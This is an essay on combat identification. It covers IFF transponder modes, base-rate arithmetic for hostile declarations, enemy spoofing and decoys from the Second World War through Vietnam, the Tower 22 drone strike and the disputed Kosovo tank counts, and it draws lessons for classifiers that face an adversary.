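# What combat identification failures show about classifiers that face an adversary

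## How combat identification works and how classifiers are judged

Combat identification is the task of deciding whether an object detected in war is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, well enough to decide whether to fire at it. For most of history soldiers did this by eye, and uniforms, flags and painted insignia exist partly to help them. In the Second World War, radar let operators find aircraft at night or through cloud, far beyond eyesight, but each aircraft appeared only as a blip, and one side's bombers made much the same blip as the other's. Engineers have worked since then on ways to identify what has been detected, including coded radio replies, libraries of radar echoes and software that recognises vehicles in images.

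A crew that mistakes a friend for an enemy may commit fratricide, also known as friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on its own or allied forces. A crew that mistakes an enemy for a friend may be killed by that enemy. Unlike most classification problems, such as finding tumours on a scan, combat identification involves an adversary who gains from both errors and can try to cause them. Eighty years of failures in this field are therefore relevant to the newer question of how far anyone should trust machine perception in targeting decisions.

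### From detection to the decision to fire

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, divides an attack into steps. The attacker first detects something, such as a blip on a radar scope or a slight movement among trees. The attacker then classifies it, which can take several steps. These may include determining whether a warm spot in the gunsight is a rock or a vehicle, whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks, and, if it is a tank, who built it and whether an ally or the enemy owns it. The attacker then decides whether to attack. Even a target known to be an enemy may be out of range or too well armoured for the weapon at hand.

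For aircraft, there is another step between detection and classification, in which the radar system builds a track, a running record of one object's position, motion and assigned identity. The track lets operators keep using what they learned about the object earlier. If a surveillance aircraft tracks a fighter from takeoff at an enemy airfield, few would dispute that the fighter is hostile. But the radar may lose the fighter when it flies behind a mountain or close to a friendly aircraft, and the echo that appears a minute later is not linked to the earlier track.

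The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described how a person, a computer or both combine several sources, each with some probability of being right, to declare an object friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Rules of engagement, the orders on who may fire at what and on what evidence, then determine how forces act on that declaration. In the Gulf War, American fighter pilots could fire at an aircraft only if it had given no friendly reply to a radio challenge, they had a positive sign that it was hostile, and an outside source such as a radar plane agreed. According to the Board, some aircraft, including the F-18, stayed out of that fight because they lacked the equipment to meet these requirements.

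### Asking the object, or observing it

The first two of those conditions correspond to the two families of identification technology. Cooperative identification needs the object to take part, for example by answering a challenge. Non-cooperative identification works from what the object looks like, emits or does, without its help.

Cooperative systems are cheap and work at long range, because it is easier to get information from an object whose crew wants to give it. But nearly all friendly forces in the area must carry the equipment before the system is of much use. Non-cooperative methods rely entirely on the observer. One such method, jet engine modulation, identifies an engine by the characteristic pattern of slight frequency shifts that its spinning fan or compressor blades produce in a radar echo. This doesn't reveal who owns the aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed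 out that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same type of engine.

Such methods are statistical classifiers. They measure features of the target, compare them with stored templates and pick the closest class. An aircraft looks very different from the side than it does head-on, so the template library has to cover every likely type from every angle and with different weapon loads. Someone must also collect the templates for enemy aircraft.

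### An exchange of question and answer

The main cooperative method is IFF, identification friend or foe, a radio system in which one side sends a challenge and a friendly transponder sends back the right reply. The long-standing American version is the Mark XII, which is a standard for signals more than a particular box. An encrypted exchange goes like this:

1. A radar detects an aircraft. The interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, sends a challenge in that direction at 1,030 megahertz. It consists of four timing pulses and then up to 32 pulses of encrypted data.
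2. The aircraft's transponder checks the data against its own secret key. If the challenge is not valid, the transponder stays silent, so that an enemy cannot make it give away the aircraft's position.
3. If the challenge is valid, the transponder sends three pulses at 1,090 megahertz in all directions, after one of 16 possible delays.
4. The interrogator matches the reply to the radar echo from the same direction, and the operator's display marks that echo as a friend.

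The system has several modes, which differ in what they ask and how well they guard the answer:

- Mode 1 is military and unencrypted, and returns a short code for the aircraft's mission.
- Mode 2 is military and unencrypted, and returns a code for the particular aircraft or unit.
- Mode 3 is unencrypted and shared with civil aviation, which calls it Mode A; it returns the four-digit code that air traffic control assigns.
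- Mode 4 is military and encrypted, and follows the exchange above.
- Mode 5 is the encrypted military successor to Mode 4.

The code changes once a day in Mode 4 but every few seconds in Mode 5, so an enemy has little time to use a recorded Mode 5 signal (Aviation Today, 2019). A Mode 5 reply can also identify the type of friendly aircraft, such as an F-15, according to Hanscom Air Force Base's *Ground, flight tests yield zero interference for AWACS interrogator*. The 552nd Air Control Wing's *AWACS receives new upgrades* reported that the Pentagon gave its aircraft until 2020 to switch to Mode 5.

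In all five modes, encrypted or not, a valid reply suggests a friend, but silence does not show what the target is. A friend's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong key, and a neutral may carry no military transponder at all. The interrogating side can also cause the failure. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office for the 2014 fiscal year, says that Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air defence system, could not come online at the start of a joint trial because the published start-up procedure for its interrogator was wrong. Mode 5 does remove one cause of silence. Just before firing, a shooter can send a "lethal interrogation" that draws a reply even from a transponder in standby. In the same trial, however, both Aegis and the Patriot missile system fell short in using this feature.

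So IFF sorts the sky into friends and unknowns. Some other method has to find the enemies among the unknowns.

### The same task as a classification problem

For the shooter, the four possible declarations reduce to two, hostile or not hostile. Each object is in fact either hostile or not, so there are four possible outcomes. As an invented example, suppose a system observes 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It correctly flags 95 percent of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

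| | Declared hostile | Not declared hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Really hostile | 95 (correct detections) | 5 (misses) |
| Really not hostile | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct rejections) |

The detection rate is 95 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-hostile objects that the system declares hostile, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. The base rate is the share of all objects that are hostile, here 1 percent, which is also the probability that any one object is hostile before there is evidence about it. The system's accuracy by the usual measure, the share of all objects it classifies correctly, is 98 percent.

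A crew about to fire needs a different number, the precision: of the objects declared hostile, how many really are? The answer is 95 out of 293, about 32 percent. Two out of three "hostile" declarations point at somebody who is not an enemy. The general relation is Bayes' rule. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

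The value of *b* does not depend on the sensor. The same system would have a precision of 98 percent if half of the objects were hostile, but only about 1 percent if friendly objects outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to 1, as in the Iraq campaign of 2003. A test with equal numbers of friends and enemies can therefore measure *d* and *f* accurately and still give its audience a badly wrong idea of how often a "hostile" label will be correct in the field.

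Bayes' rule also shows why silence on IFF is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose one of 100 aircraft is hostile and stays silent, while 95 percent of friends answer correctly. If the other 99 are all friends, about five of them are also silent, and a silent aircraft has about a one in six chance of being hostile. If half of those 99 are airliners without a military transponder, about 52 harmless aircraft are silent, and the chance drops to about 2 percent. A valid reply is much stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly, as long as hardly any enemies can produce one.

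A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same error rates checks the 293 flagged objects, about 90 enemies and 4 others remain flagged. Precision rises to 96 percent, but five more enemies are missed. The three-part rule for fighter pilots in the Gulf War followed this logic. The logic fails when the sources share a weakness. For example, two interrogators that query the same dead transponder will both get no reply, so the second adds no information.

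How certain a shooter should be before firing depends on the harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *F* the harm from shooting something that is not, and *M* the harm from letting an enemy through. Firing has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). Military practice roughly follows this rule. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted the defence of an aircraft carrier with the defence of a wide area in several layers. A single attacker that reaches a carrier can do enormous damage, so in wartime an approaching aircraft must prove itself friendly. In a layered defence, a later layer can catch what an earlier one lets through, so unknown aircraft get the benefit of the doubt. Tank crews lean towards the carrier's rule, since the tank that fires first usually wins. For the same reason, a commander who wants the fewest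 casualties will not always aim for the least fratricide, because, as the Defense Science Board argued, a force that never fires kills none of its friends but loses heavily to the enemy.

### When confidence and conditions come apart

A threshold on *p* is only as reliable as *p* itself. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 percent of the objects it gives a 90 percent chance of being hostile are hostile. A well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell objects apart. In the example above, a system that gave every object a 1 percent chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for deciding which objects are hostile.

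A classifier's calibration also depends on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a classifier was trained on a sample in which half of the objects were hostile, and it is right nine times out of ten when it reports a 90 percent probability that an object is hostile. If it is then used where only one object in a hundred is hostile, and nothing else changes, the same report will be right about 8 percent of the time. People's judgments also shift with conditions. In training exercises, air defence gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to. This can be a reasonable response to new evidence, but sometimes the next aircraft is a friendly one returning to base.

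Moving a classifier from one place to another is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was built or tested under and the conditions it is used in. Four kinds of shift need different remedies.

In an input shift, objects look different, but the same rules still determine their identities. Dust, darkness, a new viewing angle or an unfamiliar weapon load under the wing will all cause such a shift. Most of the ground fratricide in the Gulf War happened at night, while the tank simulators of the time reproduced daytime conditions much better. The natural remedy is more varied data.

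In a base-rate shift, each class looks the same as before, but the proportions of the classes change. For example, once an air force has driven out nearly all enemy aircraft, almost any unidentified aircraft is one of its own. A correction by Bayes' rule is enough, provided that someone notices the shift and knows the new base rate.

The meaning of a label can shift, so that an object looks the same but the right answer changes. For forty years, NATO regarded Soviet-built tanks as enemy tanks. In 1991, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and France flew the same French aircraft as Iraq. A perfect recogniser of tank types would not have helped tell a Syrian tank from an Iraqi one, and neither would more imagery, because the missing fact was political.

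An adversarial distribution shift is a shift that an opponent chooses to cause errors. It can take the form of any of the other three. In January 1945, near Osheim, German tanks waited for an American barrage to begin and then shelled the leading American battalion, which concluded that its own artillery was falling short and had the barrage stopped. Shells landing during one's own barrage had been a fair sign of friendly fire until the Germans timed their shelling to produce the same sign. Weather and dust affect easy and hard cases alike, so average performance over many test days gives some indication of performance on the next day. An opponent instead looks for a case that the system gets wrong and repeats it. Theorists can bound the error after a shift of limited size, but an enemy may exceed that limit.

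### How large the problem has been

The best-known figures on friendly fire come from the 1991 Gulf War, where it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat (24 percent) and caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal battle casualties (15 percent). GAO's *Combat Identification Systems*, a review by the US Congress's auditors, also gives a figure of about 24 percent for deaths. The 24 percent share shocked people because military writers had long used a rule of thumb of 2 percent.

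Part of the jump comes from the denominator, because total American losses were very low and the Iraqis did little of the effective shooting. Some in the army preferred to compare the 35 friendly fire deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which gives a figure well under 1 percent. But the Office of Technology Assessment also checked the 2 percent rule against the few older casualty surveys that were good enough to test it, and the rule held in none of them. A battalion doctor who recorded the cause of every wound in New Georgia and Burma found that friendly fire had caused 16 percent of the deaths, or 13 percent excluding weapons accidents. On Bougainville in 1944, the figure was 15 percent of deaths in the full survey and 24 percent among the roughly one in four dead whom doctors autopsied. In a Vietnam survey, four types of weapon that were almost certainly in American or allied hands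 caused 11 percent of American casualties, before counting any other friendly weapon.

Wider estimates based on these surveys vary. One study gives "at least 10 percent" in one place and perhaps 15 to 20 percent as the norm in another, while the Defense Science Board wrote 10 to 20 percent. The surveys are enough to reject the 2 percent rule, but they are too few, and include too much jungle fighting, to establish a norm for whole wars. About 10 percent seems to be the highest estimate one can make with any confidence.

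Even a reliable figure for friendly fire's share of casualties would overstate the share caused by misidentification. In a US Army review of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, mistaken identity was the main cause in 26 percent and poor coordination in 45 percent. Many victims of friendly fire died because a unit was lost or nobody had passed on its position.

### How to read an accident file

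Most of what we know about identification failures comes from accident investigations, which start because something went wrong. Investigators seldom record how often identification succeeds, such as when a battery correctly holds its fire. Without that count, we can't calculate a failure rate.

A planner needs to know how likely an aircraft is to be shot down if its transponder fails. Accident files instead give the probability that the transponder had failed, given that a friendly aircraft was shot down. These two probabilities are easy to confuse, and Bayes' rule shows how they differ. Suppose that a transponder had failed in eight out of ten shootdowns of friendly aircraft. This would not show that a failed transponder usually gets an aircraft shot down, because the files leave out every aircraft that flew home safely with a dead transponder.

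Recorded failures are also an unrepresentative sample. Friendly fire that leaves physical evidence gets recorded, while the rest is often mistaken for enemy fire. After a night battle off Guadalcanal, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells containing green dye, the colour used by another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*. In 1991 American tank rounds left traces of uranium on whatever they struck, which is one reason the friendly-fire count was so high that year. The opposite error, letting an enemy pass, leaves less evidence. Critics alleged that strict identification rules had spared an Iraqi fighter that later shot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon thought a missile fired from the ground had hit the jet, but was unsure.

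Statements about causes need similar care. Most accidents involve several errors, and preventing any one of them would have prevented the accident. One group can claim that better knowledge of where friendly units are would prevent 75 percent of fratricide, and another that better IFF would prevent 75 percent. Both can be right, because some accidents could be prevented either way. A good case file does show how a failure happened, including which signal failed, who believed what, and which check did not catch it. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen.

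Exercises are a better source of fratricide rates because instruments record every shot. At the US Army's National Training Center, where lasers stand in for guns, friendly direct fire accounted for at least 1 percent of the friendly vehicles lost. That share is probably too low, because lasers do not penetrate dust, where crews make mistakes, and because the resident opposing force was so good that it inflated total losses. In air defence trials in the early 1990s, fratricide exceeded 30 percent in some runs when fighters and missile batteries shared the same airspace. The Defense Science Board did not take that level at face value, because the participants had practised so little. In the Gulf War, ground-based missiles shot down no friendly aircraft, but the Patriot batteries were under orders throughout not to fire at aircraft. Neither the trials nor the Gulf War is therefore a good guide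 to fratricide rates in a war in which the batteries would be free to fire.

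## Identification signals the enemy could trigger or imitate

A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly only if enemies cannot produce the reply and friends are willing to give it. Opposing air forces have undermined both conditions since 1940. They copied the signals that marked friends, and they triggered each other's transponders and followed the replies to the aircraft. Crews who learned of this switched their transponders off, which made them harder for their own side to recognise.

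### Transponders in the Second World War

The earliest radio identification schemes relied on the enemy not knowing about them. In 1937, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, British engineers ran a wire along the fuselage of a few aircraft and opened and closed a switch in the middle of it, which made the radar echo grow and shrink in a regular pattern. Two years later, the US Navy got a similar effect by spinning a set of metal rods on a pole above a destroyer. The flickering echo identified a ship as American only as long as nobody else used the same signal, and an enemy could easily have copied the rods.

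The first transponders, the British Mark I and Mark II, received a radar pulse and sent back a stronger one on the same frequency, so the aircraft showed up brightly on the screen. They could not check whose radar had sent the pulse. The Mark I also needed constant adjustment in flight and gave a usable signal only about half the time.

Few British aircraft carried a transponder in the summer of 1940, and from July German bomber crews took advantage of this by slipping in among British bombers returning from night raids. The German aircraft sent no signal, but radar operators took them for British because they arrived with British aircraft. Once the German bombers had crossed the coast, the radar stations could no longer follow them.

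The Mark II became common at the end of that year, and bombers carried it over Germany. Many crews left it on there because they believed it upset the radar-controlled searchlights. Leaving it on helped the defenders, who learned to trigger the sets with their own pulses. O'Dell relates in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that the Germans, without the RAF's knowledge, came to use British IFF transmissions to tell real bombers from the false echoes of Window, the metal strips that British crews dropped to swamp German radar.

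It's hard to say how many bombers were lost because IFF gave them away. Average British losses over Germany rose from 4.1 percent in November 1943 to 6.3 percent in January 1944, but in the same months German night fighters received a new radar that Window did not affect. They also had receivers that homed on two other signals from the bombers, the navigation radar and Monica, a radar meant to warn of fighters behind. The German night-fighter commander, General Schmid, later said the navigation radar had been his most reliable means of plotting the bombers' course.

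The British did the same to German aircraft. They began with Serrate, a receiver that homed on the radar of German night fighters. Martin Streetly, in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare*, reports that one squadron made 1,180 Serrate contacts in 233 sorties during the summer of 1943 and claimed 13 aircraft destroyed. The Germans then changed to a radar on another frequency, and the squadron had only seven contacts in July 1944.

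Perfectos, which followed in November 1944, triggered the Erstling, the IFF transponder in German aircraft, and showed the British crew the direction of the reply. The crew therefore did not have to wait for the enemy to transmit. The reply was a positive sign that an aircraft was hostile, which Britain's own IFF could never provide.

German pilots had orders to keep the Erstling off until they were close to home, where their own anti-aircraft gunners needed the signal. Tired crews often forgot to switch it back on, and gunners fired on returning German fighters. As these incidents mounted, the gunners became reluctant to fire at all.

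Perfectos may have helped shoot down few aircraft. The first version was poor at finding direction, according to Streetly, and the squadron that introduced it on 27 November stopped using it on 31 December. But a countermeasure can do harm without working well. Another speaker at the same seminar had interviewed German crews who flew along radio beams to bomb Britain in 1940. They could usually hear the beam through the British jamming, but most refused to follow it over enemy territory. The jamming showed that the British knew where the beam was, and the crews feared that night fighters would be waiting along it, though the RAF had tried that a few times and caught nobody.

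Imitation could also lead defenders to disregard the genuine signal. Jack Furner, who navigated one of the RAF's jamming aircraft, described how on the night of 17 August 1944 a British force imitated a large raid heading for Kiel, and German fighters took off in large numbers to meet it. The next night, the real bombers flew to Bremen over much the same area. The German controllers took them for another deception and left them alone.

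British bomber crews made a similar error at close range. Their aircraft flew in a dense stream, so nearly every echo near a bomber came from another bomber, and Monica gave so many false alarms that crews disliked it. A later display, Fishpond, showed aircraft approaching from below, but a German fighter that flew in formation underneath looked like another bomber. Fighters with upward-firing guns attacked from that position, and O'Dell credits those guns with half of all night-fighter kills by 1945.

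### Combat Tree and Operation Bolo

American fighters used the principle behind Perfectos again over North Vietnam. The F-4 Phantom's radar-guided Sparrow missile could hit aircraft beyond visual range, but pilots usually had to see a target before they fired because the sky was full of other American aircraft. Shortly before the air battles of 1972, the US Air Force fitted some Phantoms with Combat Tree, a device that removed much of this difficulty. North Vietnamese MiG fighters carried Soviet-made transponders so that their own radar controllers and missile crews would recognise them. Combat Tree could read the transponders' replies and could also send the challenge that triggered them.

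On 10 May 1972, a flight of Phantoms under Major Robert Lodge used Combat Tree to correctly identify a group of approaching MiG-21s, and fired Sparrow missiles at them before they were in sight. A few minutes later, other MiGs that Lodge had not noticed shot him down. Combat Tree could establish that a particular aircraft was an enemy without ruling out the presence of others.

A MiG pilot who suspected that the Phantoms could detect his transponder faced the same choice as the German crews of 1944. He could leave it on and remain visible to the Phantoms, or turn it off and appear as an unknown aircraft to his own missile batteries.

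In Operation Bolo, on 2 January 1967, the Americans imitated flying habits and radio emissions rather than transponder replies. North Vietnamese controllers had learned to tell F-105 bombers, which were heavily loaded and vulnerable, from F-4 fighters by the bombers' familiar routes, heights and speeds, their call signs, and their jamming pods, which the F-4s did not carry. Colonel Robin Olds had his F-4s copy the bombers' routes, speed and call signs and carry borrowed pods. MiG-21s climbed through the cloud expecting bombers and met the F-4s instead. The Americans claimed to have shot down seven MiGs without loss, while Vietnamese accounts say five were lost.

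The controllers correctly identified the aircraft as hostile but mistook their type, and so misjudged whether to attack. Their rule had probably been right on nearly every earlier day, and it would have scored well in a test on the raids of 1966. But it relied on F-4s flying in their usual way, which their crews could choose not to do. Four days after Bolo, two F-4s posed as a weather reconnaissance flight, and American pilots claimed to have shot down two more MiG-21s.

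Some features are harder for an enemy to fake than others. Using a false call sign takes no effort, and carrying a jamming pod only requires borrowing one. The number and speed of the blades in a jet engine are much harder to change, so the radar echo from those blades is a more reliable clue. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that an enemy who knew which details of an echo a recognition system relied on would try to suppress or alter them. It concluded that the method would have to stay secret, even from some allies.

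### What encryption fixed

An unencrypted challenge or reply is a fixed pattern of radio pulses. Anyone with a receiver and a suitable transmitter can record it and send it again without understanding it, so making the pattern longer or more complicated gives little protection.

A secure exchange therefore needs a signal that depends on a secret the enemy lacks and that expires before a recording of it becomes useful. Work on an encrypted mode began in 1954, because a simple transponder would answer an enemy as readily as a friend. The result was Mode 4, which used an encrypted challenge so that an enemy could no longer trigger a reply just by sending pulses in the right format, as Perfectos and Combat Tree had done.

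Mode 4, with its daily code, was much weaker on the second property. Changing the code meant handling printed keys and setting the values mechanically. Some US Army air defence units in Europe told the Office of Technology Assessment that the keys were such a burden that they could not train properly. The Office suspected that motivation was part of the problem, as the keys had only a low level of classification. Coalitions added a further difficulty. An ally needs both the keys and compatible equipment, and if the ally later becomes an enemy, the keys can change but the equipment stays where it is. (Mode 4 also had reliability problems in the field, which bear on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.)

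Engineers knew early how to deal with recordings. In the late 1960s, the US Navy flight-tested TACIT, a system that automatically changed codes so quickly that a recorded code would be obsolete before anyone could use it. The planned Mark XV would have brought rapid code changes to the whole American force. Every set would have changed its code in step with the others, perhaps once a second, and would have spread its signal over a wide band of frequencies to make it harder to intercept or jam.

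The Pentagon cancelled the Mark XV in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost. About 25,000 Mark XII sets were then in use, and planners expected to need at least 17,000 Mark XV sets. At the expected price, not every vehicle would have received one, and the Office of Technology Assessment questioned the value of an identification system that some friends do not carry. In 1996, the Defense Science Board supported a plan to postpone major improvements to the Mark XII and focus on making the existing sets work and training people to use them.

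Mode 5 eventually provided much of what the Mark XV was meant to provide, including a spread signal and rapidly changing codes. The Pentagon's 2020 deadline for Mode 5 on its aircraft came about half a century after the Navy flew TACIT.

There is little evidence of how widely Mode 5 had been adopted by 2025 and 2026. It's reasonable to treat it as the American and NATO standard by then, but a deadline doesn't show how many aircraft, ships and missile batteries could interrogate and reply in Mode 5 on a given day, and an announcement that one wing has new equipment covers only that wing. A coalition planner could not safely assume that every friendly unit had a working set.

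### What a secure reply leaves open

Even if Mode 5 were everywhere and its cryptography were perfect, it would solve only half of the identification problem. A valid reply would prove that the aircraft carried a friendly set with a current key. But the shooter also has to interpret a missing reply, and what that means depends mostly on how friends behave.

To separate the two effects, suppose that 1,000 aircraft are in the air, 900 friendly and 100 hostile.

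| Friends who answer | Enemies who can fake an answer | Chance that an aircraft that answers is hostile | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 6% | 53% |
| 95% | none | 0% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | none | 0% | 18% |

Perfect cryptography moves the system from the first row to the second, or from the third to the fourth. In the third row, IFF is useless because friends and enemies are equally likely to answer. Whether an aircraft replies or stays silent, the chance that it is hostile remains 10 percent. With encryption, only friends reply, so a reply reliably identifies a friend. Encryption helps much less with interpreting silence, because in the fourth row 450 friends are silent along with the 100 enemies. A crew that fired at every silent aircraft would be shooting at friends more than four times out of five.

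By Bayes' rule, if a share *r* of friends answers and a share *s* of enemies can fake an answer, silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*). Cryptography can reduce *s* to zero, but the factor still cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *r*), which is 20 if 95 percent of friends answer and 2 if half do.

A defender of cryptography can reply that *r* is not independent of *s*, because crews switch their sets off for fear that the enemy will trigger them. If a transponder ignores false challenges, crews have less reason to fear this, and more friends should leave their sets on. This is probably the best argument for encrypting the challenge as well as the reply.

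Experience with the Mark XII suggests that the effect is limited, however. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they turned off their Mark XII sets as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Others described doing so more recently on flights near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. Although the Mark XII had an encrypted mode, the pilots worried that an enemy challenge, or even a friendly one, would trigger a transmission and reveal their presence. Encryption can stop an enemy from forging a reply, but the enemy can still detect the radio transmission. The Office thought that better equipment would ease the problem but that users would also have to agree on procedures. One answer is Mode 5's ability to draw a reply from a set in standby just before a shot, provided that the shooter's equipment uses it correctly.

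On a test range, crews have no reason to hide, so nearly all working sets answer and silence looks like strong evidence of an enemy. In war, the enemy can weaken that evidence without imitating anyone, by making friendly crews afraid to transmit. A library of enemy deceptions would not include this, because the change is in how friendly crews behave.

### Tower 22

Most of the cases so far involve forces that fired, or might have fired, at the wrong aircraft. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, but nobody raised the alarm. The explosion killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people.

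The first explanation came the next day, when two US officials said that the base had mistaken the drone for an American surveillance drone returning at about the same time. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported this account and added that air defences had therefore not engaged immediately. Kingston (2024) gave much the same account but said only that this was probably what had happened. Both reports were very early and relied on anonymous officials.

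A later report carried by UAS Vision, a news site on unmanned aircraft, cast doubt on this account. In it, other officials described preliminary findings that the drone had flown too low to be detected. If so, the crew could not have mistaken it for a friend. The officials also said that the base had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, only electronic systems meant to disable drones or push them off course.

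The Army's investigation supported neither version fully. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, although the Army withheld more than half of its more than 4,500 pages. According to the investigators, the watch crew saw an American drone finish its flight at 5:30 a.m. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew and a powerful surveillance camera were following the American drone as it came in to land, and nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat. The explosion came at 5:35.

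So the returning drone still played a part, but as a distraction. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", which is a different error from identifying it as friendly. The crew told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, but described two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. If one of those was the drone, somebody misclassified it as harmless, though not as an American aircraft. That remains possible because so much of the report is withheld. The published findings do not support using Tower 22 as a clear case of an enemy drone passing for a friendly one.

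Better IFF would have helped only if someone had used it to query the tracks. A secure reply from the American drone could have confirmed which track was friendly, but the other would have remained an unknown, as the radar had already shown it. The radar could not tell drones from other objects, and the Army had turned down the base's request for one that detected drones better.

The crew could also have told everyone to take cover, which was an easier decision than whether to fire. A false alarm would have disturbed the sleep of about 350 people, while a missed attack could kill them, so even a small chance that the object was hostile justified a warning. An intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier had raised that chance by describing militia plans for an attack. Soldiers would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for every bird, but the investigators also found more ordinary obstacles,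 such as exhaustion, poor drills and confusion about who could give the order. The Army afterwards cut the night shift from twelve hours to eight and assigned more leaders to the base.

According to The Washington Post, the militants may have timed their drone to arrive while a friendly drone was landing, expecting the base to have a limited view of incoming threats then. If so, they exploited a returning friendly aircraft, as the German bomber crews had in July 1940. The German crews were misidentified as friendly because of the aircraft around them, whereas at Tower 22 the landing drone kept the watch crew from looking at the attacker at all.

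## Decoys and camouflage in Kosovo and Ukraine

An enemy who cannot pass for a friend can still offer false targets. A decoy tank is meant to make an attacker classify it as hostile and use a weapon on it. Camouflage is meant to cause the opposite error, so that the attacker mistakes a real tank for part of a hedge or never notices it. Neither error immediately kills anyone on the attacker's side, so neither usually leads to an accident investigation. A decoy can also corrupt the attacker's records, because an attacker who doesn't recognise it after the strike records it as a destroyed tank.

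### Rival counts from the Kosovo war

Between March and June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from killing and expelling Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO flew about 3,000 strike sorties over Kosovo, largely in search of tanks, guns and army vehicles. Yugoslav units faced only Albanian guerrillas on the ground, so they had little need to gather in the open. They dug in, hid tanks under trees and between buildings, and stayed off the roads. NATO pilots usually flew at 15,000 feet or higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and cloud covered at least half of the sky for 72 percent of the campaign.

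Yugoslav troops also set out decoys for the pilots to bomb. *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* (Fisk, 1999) reported on the deception ten days after the bombing ended, and a headline in The Times of London soon mentioned dummy bridges and dummy soldiers as well.

By then the Pentagon had announced heavy Yugoslav losses. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had his staff review every claim, and in September he published lower figures. Pilots had hit some targets several times, and others were decoys (CBS News, 1999). In May 2000 Newsweek published far lower figures from an internal draft and accused the US Air Force of a cover-up. Bombs had "barely dented Serb artillery and armour", according to the passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*.

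| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Tentative estimate as the bombing ended |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | A general's statement |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Pilot's report plus at least one other source |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks found on the ground in July 1999 |

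NATO's reviewers began with 1,955 mission reports in which pilots said they had hit a mobile target. They accepted a strike only if something besides the pilot's report supported it, such as cockpit video, satellite images or a forward air controller's account. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), 55 percent of the accepted strikes had exactly one such source. The Independent wrote at the time that the findings "leave a lot on trust".

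The survey team had the narrower job of studying what each type of munition had done to whatever equipment remained. It visited 429 locations on foot and by helicopter, when the most recent strikes were four weeks old and the oldest about three months old.

For tanks and self-propelled guns, which look alike from the air, The Independent gave a breakdown of the 181 strikes that pilots had reported:

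- 26 had left wrecks that the team inspected.
- 67 had support from other sources but no wreck.
- 19 were duplicate reports of the same hit.
- 60 were impossible to confirm.
- 9 had struck decoys.

NATO's 93 is the sum of the first two lines, the 26 wrecks and the 67 hits without a wreck. Newsweek's 14 counts only the true tanks among the wrecks. The other 12 were self-propelled guns. So both sides accepted the same wrecks and disagreed about the other 67 hits.

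NATO argued that armies clear damaged equipment from the battlefield, and that the Yugoslavs had ten days to withdraw. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), whose author had worked on the campaign as an Air Force consultant, puts the number of Yugoslav heavy transporters at about a hundred, though that figure is open to dispute. The survey team found no drag marks. The team also searched the Mount Pastrik area, where a pilot had described a B-52 strike destroying "quite a few vehicles", and found no wrecks or fragments.

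Two other pieces of evidence don't settle how many tanks NATO destroyed. Under an arms control agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a fall of only nine. But NATO's inspectors had seen 14 destroyed tanks, so either the declarations were wrong or replacements had arrived. Fisk reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal. Clark estimated that 350 had been in Kosovo, which is consistent with 93 losses unless many more tanks left later.

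The bombing therefore destroyed at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns. It probably damaged others that the Yugoslavs drove or towed away, but nobody can now establish how many of the 67 were real vehicles. Neither 93 nor 14 is a reliable total.

### When a decoy counts as a hit

NATO reported only nine decoys among the 181 tank claims, about 5 percent, and 25 among the 1,102 validated strikes of all kinds. These figures leave out any decoys that nobody recognised. One that fooled both the pilot and the analyst would be counted as a tank among the 67.

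The two-source rule gives limited protection against this. Cockpit video shows the object from the same height as the pilot saw it, so it is good evidence that the bomb hit something but much weaker evidence of what it hit. An inspector on the ground can tell wood from steel, but only if some wreckage remains.

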